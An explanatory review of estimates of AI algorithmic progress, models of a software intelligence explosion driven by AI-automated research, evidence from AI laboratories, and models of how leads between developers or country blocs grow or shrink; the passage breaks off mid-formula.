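Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing capability. If the rate is 10× a year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 operations a year from now. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers can use distillation and already know that the capability is achievable.

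*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Several well-known estimates are near the bottom of this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year, and a guess of 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 60-fold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

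*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two simple ways to measure this kind of progress. One is to look for newer models that match an older one with less compute, and the other is to measure how much capability improves over time for the same amount of compute. MIRI's estimate uses the first method. For each of several scores on the Intelligence Index, MIRI tracks the least training compute with which any model had reached that score so far. A line through these successive records shows how quickly the compute needed to reach the score fell.

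The median rate across the scores is 16× a year, and a weighted average gives 57×, which MIRI rounds to 60×. The average depends heavily on one score, 45, where a handful of models released within seven months imply a rate of 30,000× a year. Without that score, it drops to about 25×. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that some early record-holders, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used compute inefficiently, which made later models look unusually good. Removing Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44× and leaves the median at 16×.

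The low and high estimates also measure different things. The 3× estimate covers only the initial training on text and ends in 2023. MIRI's estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages such as reinforcement learning and distillation. Newer models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which may need less training compute than an older model with the same score but more inference compute for every answer. Comparing training compute alone can therefore exaggerate the gain in efficiency.

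In data from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which models are counted. The 7.5-fold gain from methods shared across the field is about 3.5-fold a year. The compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, or at least 5-fold a year. If small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or at least 36-fold a year. The lowest rate describes typical progress. The higher rates follow whichever available model needed the least compute at each date, so they also reflect the best developers' private methods and any unusually successful tuning for the test.

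Some of the measured progress may depend on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The estimated gains work out at about 2.2× a year for models trained with 10^23 operations, but the experiments used at most 10^18, so this is a very long extrapolation. If the result holds, a follower with little compute can't count on the gains that larger developers get.

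Statistical assumptions add uncertainty. An earlier estimate by the researcher who wrote Epoch's essay assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Epoch's best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, while MIRI's overall expectation is 20×, with an interval of 2× to 200×. Even the critic of MIRI's method predicted a fall of almost 13-fold in one year for models that match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so the two sides disagree more about the method than about what will happen.

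### Matching the frontier with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used to train today's best model. It can match that model once better methods and growth in its own compute have together made up the factor of ten. The number of years this takes is

t = log 10 ÷ log(a × g),

where a is yearly catch-up progress and g is the yearly growth of the follower's compute. If its compute doesn't grow, g is 1.

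| Catch-up progress per year | Follower's compute stays the same | Follower's compute triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 8 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 months |

With constant compute, the follower needs about two years at the low rate and seven months at the high rate. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need twice as long in every case. These are the times needed to match today's frontier, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

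At least one recent case falls near the fast end of the table. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch's index. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eleventh as many. The comparison is rough because the figure for GPT-5 is speculative and Kimi K2.5 scores slightly lower.

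The formula also provides a check on the measured lags. If open-weight developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute and triple it each year, a six-month lag implies catch-up progress of about 33× a year. A four-month lag implies more than 300×, which is hard to believe. An eight-month lag, twice Epoch's headline figure, implies about 10×, the same as Epoch's best guess. Either the best open-weight developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, or their true lag is probably closer to eight months than to four.

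### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Followers might catch up much faster if AI systems did most AI research. Suppose the leader's model designs a better model, which then designs an even better one. A rival could buy access to the newest model and use it to build the next one, without paying for the research behind the earlier ones. According to this fast-follower argument, self-improving AI therefore wouldn't secure a lasting lead.

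However, the leader could keep its best model for internal use and sell only a weaker version, a specialised model or finished products. It could also make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer uses the models it sells or by hiding the reasoning behind their answers. These restrictions would lengthen the follower's lag. If the leader released every model six months after starting to use it internally, a rival that took six months to match public models would be a year behind the leader's best internal model.

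A leader that withholds its model gives up revenue that could pay for more chips. If a competitor sells an equally good model, the leader loses customers and followers can learn from the competitor's model instead. Partial restrictions may not be enough to stop distillation. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens from Claude, Anthropic could have blocked 96% of them and still left MiniMax with the 4 billion that were enough to distil R1. A leader could also forbid customers from using its model to build rival systems, but that work may be hard to tell apart from ordinary programming.

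The fast-follower argument is strongest when the rival has about as much compute as the leader. An AI system that does research needs chips to test its ideas and train the next model, and a rival that buys access to the system doesn't get those chips. A leader with ten times the compute can use the same system earlier, at a lower cost and for many more experiments. If a small developer found a much better method, the leaders could copy it and apply it at a larger scale before the small developer had built a new data centre.

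Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow over the next few years, as leading developers use more and better AI systems in their own research. Capability gaps could then widen even if the leaders' share of compute stayed the same.

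## How far AI research can speed itself up

A developer can use its best model to write code, propose experiments and analyse the results. This work improves the developer's software, which here means everything except the chips: training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model. With better software, the same chips can run more copies of the model or train a more capable one, so the next round of research has more or better AI researchers. If AI progress kept accelerating in this way without any new chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion.

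The loop has to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. For example, they can remove duplicated text from a training dataset only once. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the loop and diminishing returns with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

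Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles every time. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second doubling takes three papers, written in a month and a half, and the third takes 4.5 papers, written in just over a month. If this pattern never ended, efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start.

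### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research so far, not the amount per month. As a formula,

software efficiency = constant × (cumulative effort)^r

To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes

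2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is less than 1 when r is above 1, and more than 1 when r is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's two examples, r is about 0.6 and 1.7. The table shows how other values work out if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of the second doubling | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become 1,024 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
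| 0.7 | 40 days | 296 days | 1,605 days |
| 0.8 | 36 days | 219 days | 738 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 121 days | 188 days |
| 1.4 | 25 days | 105 days | 144 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 73 days | 80 days |

Progress can be very fast at first even if r is below 1. With an r of 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this 32-fold gain with how much the best AI systems currently improve in a year, including the gains from new chips. The value of r matters more the longer the process continues. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the time to a 32-fold gain by about three months, and the time to a 1,024-fold gain by a year and a half.

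The formula can't hold forever, because r would fall as software approached physical limits. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually slows long before it reaches infinity and follows an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows when growth in AI research would slow.

### Estimates from human research

Researchers can estimate r before research is fully automated by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson mainly use analyses by Epoch AI, which measure effort by the number of researchers in a field. The estimate for language models and the range for chess come from a later collection of published results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

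| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | – |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the fields they had estimates for. They cite preliminary work by Epoch that estimated r to be at least as high for language models, and they conclude r is probably above 1. The later estimate for language models supports that conclusion. But the ranges for image recognition and chess both include values below 1, and the research behind all these estimates took place while AI companies were also buying many more chips. If some of the progress came from running more experiments on those chips, estimates of r that count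 only researchers are too high.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. As a rough example, suppose researchers account for a third of spending and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, while compute accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows about threefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, r is 1.0, compared with 1.2 if only researchers are counted. If they become ten times as efficient, as Epoch guesses for catch-up progress, r is 2.1 instead of 2.5. The estimate of r therefore depends less on whether compute is counted than on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain.

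Most of these estimates also concern training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how much compute each one uses. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, but point out that a developer can also use more efficient training to build a more capable model. They think these capability gains matter more than reducing the compute each researcher uses, and that leaving them out makes their case for an explosion conservative.

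### Too few chips for experiments

How much a shortage of chips for experiments would limit AI researchers depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. It measures how easily more careful thought can replace tests. Economists often combine two such inputs as

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is total research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ sets the importance of compute. The table shows how much total effort grows when labour increases and compute stays the same, if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

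| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | 330× |

When σ is below 1, total effort approaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers the company adds. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model of progress in algorithms:

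rate of improvement = θ·A^φ·F^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. In this model, r = λ/(1−φ), and the condition for an explosion on fixed chips depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simpler model.
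- If σ equals 1, (1−γ) × r must be above 1. If compute and labour are equally important, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, φ must be above 1. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time. If the two are easy to substitute, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. If σ is 2.58, doubling wages relative to the price of compute would make a company use six times as much compute per researcher, while if σ is zero, the ratio wouldn't change.

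The first specification compares compute per employee with these relative prices and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Each such experiment has become more expensive as models have grown, even though computing has become cheaper. This specification gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

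The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates would be the same for any constant share, but both could be wrong if the share changed over time. The second is especially vulnerable, because fixing the share means that a company can always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu then have to estimate how companies trade labour against an input that, by assumption, never changes.

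### Learning from small experiments

Developers can avoid some large experiments by testing ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a developer could run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't remove the bottleneck if σ is below 1. The developer gets the thousandfold increase only once, while its AI workforce keeps growing. To avoid the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests.

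Eth and Davidson also expect better algorithms to reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes ten times as efficient, researchers can repeat an old experiment with a tenth of the chips. However, a developer will probably use the same gain to train a more capable model. If researchers can only tell whether new ideas work by testing them at that model's scale, each test takes as many chips as before. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed capability or must always work near the frontier.

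In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the estimated gains came from changes that help more at larger scale, which is a reason to run larger tests. Someone who tested the Transformer at a single small size would have underestimated it. But small tests at several sizes can show that an advantage grows with scale, so researchers don't always need a frontier-scale run to spot a good idea.

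In practice, the number of chips wouldn't stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps other fields and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of work elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower than feedback inside AI companies.

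### More capable researchers or more of them

Running more copies of a model doesn't help with tasks that none of the copies can do. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, therefore separates AI's capability from its efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its research output per unit of compute on those tasks. If AI does a task better with the same compute, that counts as higher efficiency.

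A software explosion requires AI's capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough. If AI can do only half of all research tasks, people still have to do the other half, even with unlimited copies of the AI. In Tadepalli's baseline model, total research output then can't exceed about six times what people would achieve alone. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, a company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. Its total output is then limited to what its human workers and that fixed AI workforce could produce together, and diminishing returns eventually slow progress.

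Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. For efficiency, the calculation resembles earlier estimates of r: algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07,

which is barely enough. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. A little under half of the growth in time horizons came from better software rather than more training compute, and this share alone gives a return of 3.45.

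These estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli repeats the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the runs, only the return for capability does in 37%, only the return for efficiency does in 7%, and neither does in 7%. The 49% depends on the range chosen for each input, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

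Efficiency is the more likely obstacle and the harder one to measure. Tadepalli combines four estimates of yearly progress, ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. Used individually, they would give returns between 0.1 and 1.4. Epoch's best guess of tenfold catch-up progress would give 2.7, but that figure includes savings from copying and distillation, which help a leading developer less.

The estimate for capability may be too optimistic because it extrapolates from METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks to all AI research. An AI system could complete longer and longer tasks of this kind without learning to choose a promising research question. The model behind the estimate also leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% figure depends on the assumption that the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu investigated doesn't exist.

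### Delays and temporary bursts

A better model helps with research only after the developer has trained, tested and deployed it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay and calculates a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives development ÷ rate at which research gets harder

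Suppose a discovery makes a developer's AI 1% better at research than it would otherwise have been. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and research is fast compared with the time it takes to build a new model, the advantage grows to 1.5% after one development cycle and 2.25% after two. If the number is 0.6, the advantage shrinks to 0.6% and then 0.36%. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and annual cycles, no amount of extra staff or compute can make the advantage grow faster, but halving the cycle to six months would bring it to 2.25% by the end of the first year.

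In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips and staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A developer can therefore improve its models very quickly even if its loop is too weak to sustain itself. A loop that has just become strong enough to sustain itself may be hard to distinguish from ordinary fast progress. Developers can also strengthen each other's loops. If each of two developers has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, the number for the pair is 1.1.

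The number can fall again as good ideas run out, which would turn an explosion into a temporary burst. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this can happen when AI is good at improving only part of the system. Suppose two steps of training each use half of the compute, and AI makes the first step ten times as efficient. Compute use falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the first step needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. This might happen if AI is much better at optimising code, where a computer can quickly check the result, than at designing new kinds of models.

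The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become far better at optimising algorithms while improving more slowly at work that is harder to check, including much of what businesses need. Progress inside an AI company could then accelerate without economic output accelerating to a similar degree.

### Is the current loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the current feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, is too weak to sustain an acceleration. To sustain one, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research and development at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched.

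The ratio of these numbers, 0.6, is comparable to Burtsev's reproduction number. With feedback of that strength, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as without it (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)) if human research effort and experiment compute kept growing steadily. This acceleration would end if those inputs stopped growing.

Neither percentage is well established. For example, the threshold depends on r and would double to about 30% if r were half as high. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, the gain per point has also been rising recently, so the loop may become strong enough even if it isn't yet.

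Anthropic and outside researchers disagree about how much individual productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity uplift of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it observed, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. It reads the model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, as implying about eight times.

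These estimates imply quite different speedups today. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess, 1.6 times as fast on the AI Futures Project's model and only 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is closer to Redwood's figure, and its interval excludes 1.3. This is some evidence that Anthropic underestimated the effect of AI assistance, but the company was spending far more on research compute, which could explain part of the speed-up. The fourfold uplift is also doubtful, since people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Redwood is sceptical of it and says it would expect much faster AI progress if the figure were true.

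### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's research that AI carries out, not how much faster the research becomes. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads.

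Even if the 26% figure is correct, it doesn't imply a dramatic acceleration. If AI could do only 26% of research tasks, research output in Tadepalli's baseline model could reach at most about 2.2 times what people could achieve alone, however many copies of Claude the company ran. If extra work on one task couldn't make up for a shortfall in another, the limit would be 1.35 times. The rapid rise in AI's share of tasks therefore matters more than its current level, because the limit climbs steeply as the human share shrinks. If AI could do 80% of tasks, the limit in the baseline model would be about 60 times.

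The share of code that AI writes is an even less direct measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the researcher's output would rise by only two-thirds. Anthropic is delegating more of its AI development to Claude, but its *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

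Some tests of whether AI can replace researchers have also become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A survey that small can miss large differences between kinds of research, and Anthropic's safety claim depended on its own employees' answers.

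Trials outside the AI laboratories suggest that AI has been better at short, well-defined research tasks than at deciding what to do. Eth and Davidson cite early evidence that AI systems could beat experts on some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but that people did better when both had more time. That result predates March 2025, and time horizons have grown so much since then that it is weak evidence of how long current models can keep up. The models' judgement may have improved less, since METR's staff did not find the evaluations that AI models designed for them in 2026 useful.

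*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the evidence is too limited to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to publish, and Tadepalli notes that each company reports different statistics. OpenAI also reports that AI has sped up its research, but this doesn't show whether its feedback loop is stronger or weaker than Anthropic's.

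Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The rate of algorithmic improvement would probably be the most useful of these. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

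## When a small lead grows and when it shrinks

If AI systems speed up AI research, a developer that is a few months ahead gets that speedup a few months earlier. This doesn't necessarily lengthen its lead, because a follower that goes through the same stages gets the same speedup later. But even if the lead stays the same number of months, the gap in capability can become enormous.

### Two developers on the same path

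Suppose a leader has effective compute C(t) at time t, and a follower takes exactly the same path a fixed time τ later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

R = C(t) ÷ C(t − τ).

The shape of growth determines what happens to R:

- Under power-law growth, C(t) = a·t^k, so R = (t ÷ (t − τ))^k. As t grows, τ becomes small in comparison and R falls towards 1.
- Under exponential growth, C(t) = a·e^(gt), so R = e^(gτ), which never changes.
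- Under hyperbolic growth, C(t) = a ÷ (T − t)^k, which would reach infinity at date T. Then R = (1 + τ ÷ (T − t))^k, which rises without limit as T approaches.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, growth follows a power law when r, the returns to research, is below 1, is exponential when r equals 1, and is hyperbolic when r is above 1. The table shows R for a follower four months behind. In every row, the leader's effective compute initially grows at a rate of tenfold a year.

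| r | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (power law) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 (hyperbolic) | 2.1 | 3.1 | 14 | 5,100 |

The rows are hard to tell apart at first, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The last figure for hyperbolic growth is unrealistic. It applies about five weeks before the formula reaches infinity, and real growth would slow before then.

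Faster progress also widens the gap that a given lag represents, even if the pace is steady. At tenfold growth a year, a developer four months behind trails the leader by a factor of 10^(4/12), or about 2.2. If developers made ten such years of progress in one year, the same lag would mean a factor of 10^(40/12), or more than 2,000.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the hyperbolic case to national economies. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. But if growth rates keep rising for long enough, the country that starts ahead could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

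### Unequal research compute and spillovers

Some developers have more research compute than others, so they don't follow identical paths. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. A developer with twice its rival's research compute would then progress about 1.4 times as fast. While the leader makes a year of progress, the rival would make about 8.5 months' worth. A four-month lead, measured by how long ago the leader was at the rival's level, would grow to about 7.5 months after a year.

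The square root is an assumption, and the delay from cutting research compute can be smaller if compute is growing quickly. In Gan's model, installed compute doubles every six months, and a developer that halves its research compute takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a fixed stock of chips, it would take 25.5 months. The delay is smaller when compute is growing because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

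Spillovers, such as published methods and distillation, pull the other way. Suppose they close a fixed proportion s of the gap each year. For a leader with twice the research compute,

change in the gap per year = 3.5 months − s × gap.

The gap grows if it starts below 3.5 ÷ s months and shrinks if it starts above, until it reaches that level. The table shows where it settles.

| Time in which spillovers alone would halve the gap | Leader has 2 times the research compute | Leader has 10 times the research compute |
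|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 months | 3.0 months |
| 6 months | 2.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 12 months | 5.1 months | 11.8 months |
| 24 months | 10.1 months | 23.7 months |

A permanent compute advantage therefore doesn't have to keep lengthening the lead. If open-weight developers have a tenth of the leaders' research compute and trail by four to eight months, this simple model implies that spillovers halve the gap every four to eight months.

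Spillovers of this strength wouldn't stop the capability gap from growing if research accelerated. If the leader has twice the other developer's research compute and spillovers halve the gap in a year, the other developer lags by 5.1 months. If both developers' research became ten times as fast, that lag wouldn't change, but the leader's advantage in effective compute would rise from a factor of about 2.6 to about 17,000.

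The lag itself could lengthen if people can pass on only a limited amount of information each month. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks, spying and ordinary copying happen at a human pace, so they wouldn't become 100 times as fast if research did. The argument is weaker for distillation, since a follower can collect answers from a stronger model automatically.

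### Revenue that buys more chips

A leader can also widen its advantage through sales, even if AI contributes nothing to research. A better model attracts customers and investors, and their money buys more chips for building the next model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's success to this loop, which also draws in talented staff. The loop began before AI tools were good enough to speed up research much.

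The loop is stronger when more customers switch to the better model. Suppose two developers spend the same fraction of their revenue on research compute. If the leader wins 60% of sales, it can buy 1.5 times as much compute as its rival. Under the square-root rule, the rival then makes as much progress in a year as the leader makes in 9.8 months. If the leader wins 80%, it can buy four times as much compute, and the rival's year of progress takes the leader only six months.

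So far, customers haven't concentrated on a single developer, and usage on OpenRouter has become more spread out across developers. The leader's advantage also takes time to build, because developers order much of their computing capacity more than a year in advance, and a rival can catch up before the leader's new chips arrive.

The loop has helped Anthropic and OpenAI pull ahead of other developers more than it has helped either pull ahead of the other. According to Second Thoughts, most insiders thought in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had taken the lead in the areas that mattered most. A few months later, many were returning to OpenAI's tools for coding and research. Anthropic was having frequent outages, and its sales had grown so fast that it lacked the chips to serve its customers well.

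Companies with other sources of income can keep competing without winning many AI customers. Google, for example, pays for chips with profits from its existing businesses. By November 2026, its best model was only two points behind OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis's index. Second Thoughts was therefore probably premature when it argued that spring that Google couldn't keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic despite its money, staff and chips.

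### RAND's model of two competing blocs

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, combines several of these feedback loops in a model of two competing blocs of countries. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself and the other bloc can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. The term refers to economic growth and doesn't imply that the leading bloc could defeat the other in a war.

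The model tracks the gap in the quality of AI technology, x, and the gap in how widely the blocs use AI, z. When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

If λx and λz are negative, copying and catch-up close the gaps. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. Both gaps shrink to zero if

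λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ.

For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, so the gaps grow even though technology still spreads to the follower.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader's use of AI, but it can also protect the leader. A richer bloc can build more data centres, use more AI and learn more from it. Sytsma adds a hardware gap that closes at rate λh and grows with the income gap at rate μ. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the follower can catch up only if

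λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ.

When λx and λh are −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the gaps grow if β is above 0.6. If the leader reinvests twice as strongly, with μ at 0.1, they grow if β is above 0.2. Where hardware is plentiful, slow investment in other capital, such as factories, delays the income gap but doesn't change whether it eventually grows.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend as much on it in one year as the follower earns in ten.

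These shares are weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because they depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. That range runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the simulations assume that a technology gap widens by itself. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps, and only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others produced one. Many of the remaining "divergent" runs barely diverged, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

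The upper end of the range comes partly from Eth and Davidson's work on software explosions. Sytsma assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied the rest. The quarter is an assumption about spillovers, and a smaller share would lower the limit in proportion. In the model, catch-up also doesn't get stronger as the gap widens. If it did, some of the gaps that grow forever would level off, though they could still be very large.

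The follower can sometimes prevent a hundredfold gap by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and making it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. Sytsma simulated such restrictions, starting when the leader became five times as rich as the follower. Strong restrictions prevented 93% of the hundredfold gaps in runs where technology gaps close by themselves, but only 12% in runs where they widen by themselves. Limiting the leader's sales and partnerships in other countries was much less effective in both cases.

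Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this best in the runs where the technology gap widens on its own. In those runs, strong restrictions that start early prevent about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. In the other runs, strong restrictions work about equally well at any of the earlier starting points. A follower that is already five times poorer than the leader may also be unable to impose such restrictions.

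### What competition does to the use of compute

Developers can respond to a close race by giving more of their compute to research. In Gan's model, identical AI labs divide their compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each lab gains from finishing early, partly because a head start improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every lab.

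A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the risk by more than a certain hurdle. If one rule sets the same pace for every lab, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate, r, which here has nothing to do with returns to research. For N labs that race, it is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

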